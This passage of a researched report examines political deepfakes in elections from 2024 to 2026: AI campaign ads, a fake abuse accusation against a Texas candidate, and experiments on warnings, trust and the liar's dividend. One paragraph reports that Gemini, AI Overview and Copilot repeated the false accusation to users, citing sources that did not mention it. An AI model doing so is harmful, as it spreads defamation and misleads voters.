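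Even a complete list of fakes would not show how many votes they had changed. To measure that, researchers would have to compare people who saw a fake with similar people who did not, which is difficult because those who see a fake about a politician often already disliked that politician. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute used a rougher method, comparing election results with polls. According to Government Technology, they looked at more than 100 national elections held since 2023, identified AI interference in 19, and found no clear sign that it had significantly changed the results.

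That is decent evidence against large effects. But polls are often wrong by two or three points, so they would not reveal a fake that moved the vote by half a point, which can decide a close election. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, said in *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy* (2024) that deepfakes did not seem to have been decisive in any election he and his colleague knew of. The evidence supports that claim, but not the stronger claim that deepfakes changed no votes.

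### The 2026 midterms

Two years later, AI content was no longer rare. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the US midterms of November 2026, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 such ads by May, 164 by early September and 220 by 11 October, when spending stood at $137 million.

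One reason for the increase is that campaigns had become less worried about a backlash. PolitiFact described a November 2025 study in which campaigns were still wary of generative AI because they feared a bad reaction from the press and the public. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the Trump administration's regular use of AI imagery had since made it seem normal. If fear of a bad reaction held campaigns back in 2024, the scarcity of AI content that year was only partly a sign that older methods were good enough.

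Only part of the $187 million was spent on deepfakes. As Rogelberg (2026) explains in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, some ads used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake. Others showed opponents saying things they had never said. In the Texas Senate race, the Republican Ken Paxton ran an ad in which an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and gave an invented monologue about God and gender. Paxton put his own name to the ad, whereas researchers in 2018 had mostly imagined deepfakes as the work of anonymous forgers.

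More than 70% of the 220 videos did not disclose that they contained AI. No federal rule required them to, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). The project says its count is certainly too low because coders can't always tell when an ad uses AI. The share without disclosure is probably too low as well, because the project finds some AI ads by searching for disclaimers and is therefore more likely to miss ads that have none.

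Talarico was also the target of a more traditional deception. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated appeared on X and falsely accused him of sexual abuse. More than 850,000 people viewed it in a day before X suspended the account. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the analysis company Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, the network behind the fake hit-and-run story about Harris. The tactic, a false witness making a shocking accusation shortly before a vote, had hardly changed in two years, except that this time the witness was probably AI-generated.

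In a newer development, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation the following morning to users who asked about it, according to NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. AI Overview cited sources that did not mention the matter. The false claim was online before any authoritative rebuttal, so the chatbots had little else to draw on. According to *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), chatbots did well at rejecting conspiracy theories in other tests, but a new accusation is harder for them because nobody has debunked it yet.

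This is a problem for Simon and Altay's argument, which depends on people discounting claims from sources they have no reason to trust. A voter who would ignore an anonymous account on X might believe the same accusation in an answer from Google. NewsGuard's test didn't measure how many voters received such an answer. Bode and Groome cite a Pew survey in which only 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, though people who saw an AI summary above their search results may not have counted that as using a chatbot.

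*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) lists Talarico, who won, among the most deepfaked candidates of the year. Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90% of the AI ads, and their party suffered heavy losses. These results don't show whether AI content lost Talarico votes or reduced Republican losses. The experiments on political advertising are better evidence, and they suggest that AI-made ads had small effects, as most ads do. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had many things left to try.

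## Whether deepfakes and warnings about them reduce trust

Wardle and Gregory both worried that alarm about deepfakes could damage trust. People might also lose trust because they see deepfakes, or because politicians dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Deepfakes could reduce trust even if nobody raised the alarm, and politicians were calling true reports fake long before deepfakes existed. Only experiments on warnings therefore directly test whether alarm does harm.

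### Seeing a deepfake

Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick of Loughborough University ran an early and much-cited experiment in Britain on whether deepfakes reduce trust, and summarised it on the political science site Good Authority. They used a 2018 BuzzFeed video in which an AI-generated Barack Obama insults Donald Trump, then a split screen reveals that the comedian Jordan Peele is doing the voice. They randomly assigned 2,005 people to watch a four-second cut with only the insult, a 26-second cut that also left out the reveal, or the whole video. They then asked whether Obama had ever used that insult about Trump.

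About 16% said yes, and people who saw a deceptive cut were no more likely to be fooled than those who saw the full video with the reveal. But about 36% of them said they didn't know, compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full video. People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less, by about 0.18 points on a four-point scale, even after Vaccari and Chadwick accounted for people's earlier trust in it.

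The deceptive cuts made fewer than one in ten viewers unsure. Averaged over everyone who saw one, the estimated loss of trust through uncertainty was about 0.015 points, and Vaccari and Chadwick found no further effect. The comparison group had just seen an explanation of how deepfakes work, and there was no group that watched nothing, so the experiment can't show whether the fakes lowered trust or the explanation raised it. If the explanation raised it, that would support warning people.

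The rate of deception was probably low in part because the insult was so unlikely. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes an American experiment from autumn 2020 in which a deepfake of an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren deceived 42% of viewers. The same scandal was about as deceptive in text or audio. If being fooled makes people less trusting, an ordinary false article may reduce trust as much as a deepfake does.

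Deepfakes can also reduce trust in the person they show. PsyPost reports an American and Dutch experiment in which deepfakes hurt politicians' reputations, though the effect had mostly faded by the end of the week. Watching the fake twice hurt reputations more among Americans but didn't make its claims more believable. This seems to conflict with Wardle's view that repetition makes a false story stick, although two viewings are far fewer than the months of posts she had in mind.

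### Being warned about deepfakes

In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) tested warnings in two online experiments in 2020. In the first, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. Above the clip, some also saw a warning that computer scientists were increasingly worried about deepfakes, which could convincingly show people saying things they had never said.

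Participants then used a seven-point scale to rate how strongly they agreed that the video was fake. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the real recording, so it made people more suspicious without making them any better at telling the two apart.

The second experiment used a genuine 2002 clip of Mitt Romney, a Republican, promising to protect a woman's right to choose. All 1,925 participants knew his party, so the clip was likely to surprise them. The warning raised the share who thought it was a deepfake from 24% to 35%, and the average rating by 0.26 points. It also made participants 14 percentage points less likely to say, correctly, that Romney had ever supported access to abortion.

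This is the strongest evidence that alarm about deepfakes does harm, because a true statement about them left more people with a false belief about a real politician. But the warning appeared directly above the clip, so participants could reasonably take it as a hint about the clip. Someone who reads a worrying article days before watching a speech gets no such hint. Ternovski and colleagues acknowledge this difference, though they point out that people may also see far more coverage of deepfakes than a single message. They tested only alarmist wording, and they caution that other ways of informing voters might not have the same effect.

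In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test, on misinformation in general rather than deepfakes, with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, while a control group saw none of these. Everyone then rated the accuracy of true and false claims on a four-point scale.

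In the US, fact-checks reduced belief in the false claims by about 0.36 points, and the other measures that worked reduced it by 0.14 to 0.27. Four of the six versions also made Americans more sceptical of true claims, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. Four also did so in Poland, by 0.13 to 0.16 points, but the effects in Hong Kong were not statistically significant. Hoes and colleagues think this harm could outweigh the benefit, because people see much more true news than false, so even a small rise in general scepticism affects a lot of accurate information.

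Two of their other results weaken the case against alarm. Most of the measures did not change trust in the seven institutions they asked about, which included journalists, scientists and the government. When they surveyed the Americans again a week later, all the effects had gone. Wardle's 2019 warning was about trust in sources and institutions, and a brief rise in doubt about particular claims is a much smaller harm. However, testing the effect of two posts is a weak way to measure what years of headlines might do.

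The experiment also included a calmer version of the news coverage, which told readers that misinformation was not widespread. This version raised Americans' scepticism of true claims by 0.132 points, compared with 0.125 for the ordinary coverage. More than a third of participants failed a check on whether they had noticed what their posts said, so the difference between the versions may have been too faint to affect them. But if the result is right, any mention of misinformation makes people more suspicious, and even a reassuring article about deepfakes could do so.

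The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed Americans what looked like secret footage of a fictional official admitting to taking a bribe. Some saw a real recording of an actor and others saw a deepfake. A general reminder that deepfakes exist did not make viewers of either version significantly more likely to call it fake, contrary to what Ternovski and colleagues had found. The reminder did make viewers less sure that the official was guilty. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average guilt rating fell from 2.18 to 1.49 for the real recording and from 2.14 to 0.73 for the deepfake.

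Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that people should avoid general warnings altogether. Their results could also mean that the warning worked roughly as it should, since the reminder reduced reliance on the deepfake about twice as much as reliance on the real recording. But with only about 40 people in each group, this difference was not statistically significant. The experiment is too small to support a rule against general warnings or to show that they help.

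### Calling genuine evidence fake

On 11 August 2024 Trump claimed on his social network, Truth Social, that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a photograph of the crowd at her rally at Detroit's airport four days earlier. Thousands of people had attended, and reporters' photographs and video showed the same crowd. In 2020 Wardle had said that such denials of real events worried her more than deepfakes did.

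Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether politicians benefit from falsely calling true stories misinformation, and reported them in *The Liar's Dividend*. Participants read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which a politician had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. In most of the experiments, the politician then either said nothing or falsely called the story misinformation. Some of these denials stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and others blamed political opponents.

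Both kinds of denial worked against written reports, raising support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal without a denial said they would not support the politician, compared with between 32% and 34% of those who also read a denial. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat more favourable.

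The denials failed against video in three of four tests. The exception was in November 2022, when blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. By then only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in February 2021, so growing awareness may have made the excuse more believable. Schiff and colleagues suggest that partisan feeling could explain the result instead, since the midterm elections had just taken place. They finished collecting data before most people had used generative AI, so their reassuring finding about video may be out of date.

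The denials did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence, but trust had limited room to fall, since at most a third of the participants who heard no denial said they trusted the media. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a denial than after an apology. The apology may have caused this difference by raising trust, because it confirmed that the reporters were right.

It is also unclear how much of the liar's dividend comes from public worry about fakes. Only one experiment has compared calling a story misinformation with simply denying it, and calling it misinformation did not win politicians significantly more support. Ternovski and colleagues' results suggest that a warning about deepfakes would make a false denial more believable, but neither team tested a warning and a denial together.

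Trump's claim about the crowd doesn't match these experiments closely. He was attacking evidence of a rival's popularity rather than trying to escape a scandal of his own, and Schiff and colleagues did not test photographs. His claim was also unusually easy to disprove because there were so many witnesses and cameras at the airport. A private recording from one source would be harder to show was genuine.

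Trump has used the excuse since then. *CivicBench* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated political video, cites a September 2025 Associated Press story in which he said a video of items being thrown from the White House was AI-generated, after his own team had indicated it was real.

Audiences don't always believe claims that a recording is fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines replies to a Sudanese politician called Ardol, who said on Twitter that a recording was AI-generated. Most commenters rejected his claim because they thought the recording's insider jokes and local jargon were beyond what AI could produce at the time. That was a sensible test, but it becomes less reliable as the software improves.

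### What to tell voters

Not warning people about deepfakes also has risks. The American Prospect (April 2026) described a deepfake from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee in which James Talarico appeared to read out his own old social media posts. The label "AI Generated" was in tiny type in a corner, where many voters could miss it. Experts told the magazine that voters needed to take more care, especially because governments and technology companies were not doing enough to help them. That argument is stronger than it was in 2020, when there were hardly any deepfakes to warn people about.

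Experts at a British government roundtable also supported teaching people to judge what they see. But the notes from the roundtable, *Deepfakes and media literacy* (Government Office for Science, 2025), state that public awareness of deepfakes can reduce trust in institutions, and cite two studies for this. In Vaccari and Chadwick's study, the people who received an explanation of deepfakes were the least uncertain. The other study, judging by its title, is about people who fell for a deepfake. Neither is good evidence that awareness itself reduces trust.

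In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024), Schiff and colleagues recommend labelling, education and more fact-checking. They have some evidence that fact-checking can eliminate the liar's dividend, but they also acknowledge that raising awareness can add to distrust.

Specific advice may do less harm than general alarm, but the evidence is limited. In Hoes and colleagues' experiment, tips on spotting false news did not significantly increase scepticism of true claims in any of the three countries, whereas news coverage of misinformation did in two. The tips only slightly reduced belief in false claims in the US and had no significant effect on it in Poland.

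Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, had better results with tips about AI images, such as checking for extra fingers or impossible shadows. They recruited 1,200 Americans. Without any training, participants recognised 61% of the fakes. Written tips raised this to 69%, and tips with example pictures to 74%. A game, practice with feedback and an explanation of how the technology works made no significant difference. (An author of another study writes in The Conway Daily Sun that both written information and games helped people spot political deepfakes, so games may depend on the design.)

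Geissler and colleagues' data don't establish their claim that the tips maintained trust in real images. People who saw the example pictures correctly identified 80% of real photographs, compared with 84% in the untrained group. The true difference could plausibly range from a gain of about one percentage point to a loss of about nine. The improvement in spotting fakes was also no longer statistically significant two weeks later. Tips about extra fingers go out of date as image generators stop making such mistakes.

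Labelling a particular fake avoids casting doubt on everything else, but it only partly reduces the fake's influence. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment, people who had been told that the video was a deepfake still rated the official's guilt at 0.62, compared with −0.29 for a group who couldn't hear the confession. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found much the same in a British experiment with 1,250 people, where a deepfake witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. Labels also have to be accurate, because when Clark and Lewandowsky labelled the real recording a deepfake, viewers leaned towards believing it was fake.

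Another option is to warn voters about a particular kind of lie. Before the 2024 election, the R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process* advised them to watch for deepfakes about the voting process rather than the candidates. A voter who hears that a polling place has closed can check with the election office without judging whether the voice was real. Such a warning would help against the cloned faith leader whom Wardle imagined, and it gives people little reason to doubt a genuine speech. None of these experiments tested such advice, so its advantage over general warnings is plausible but unproven.
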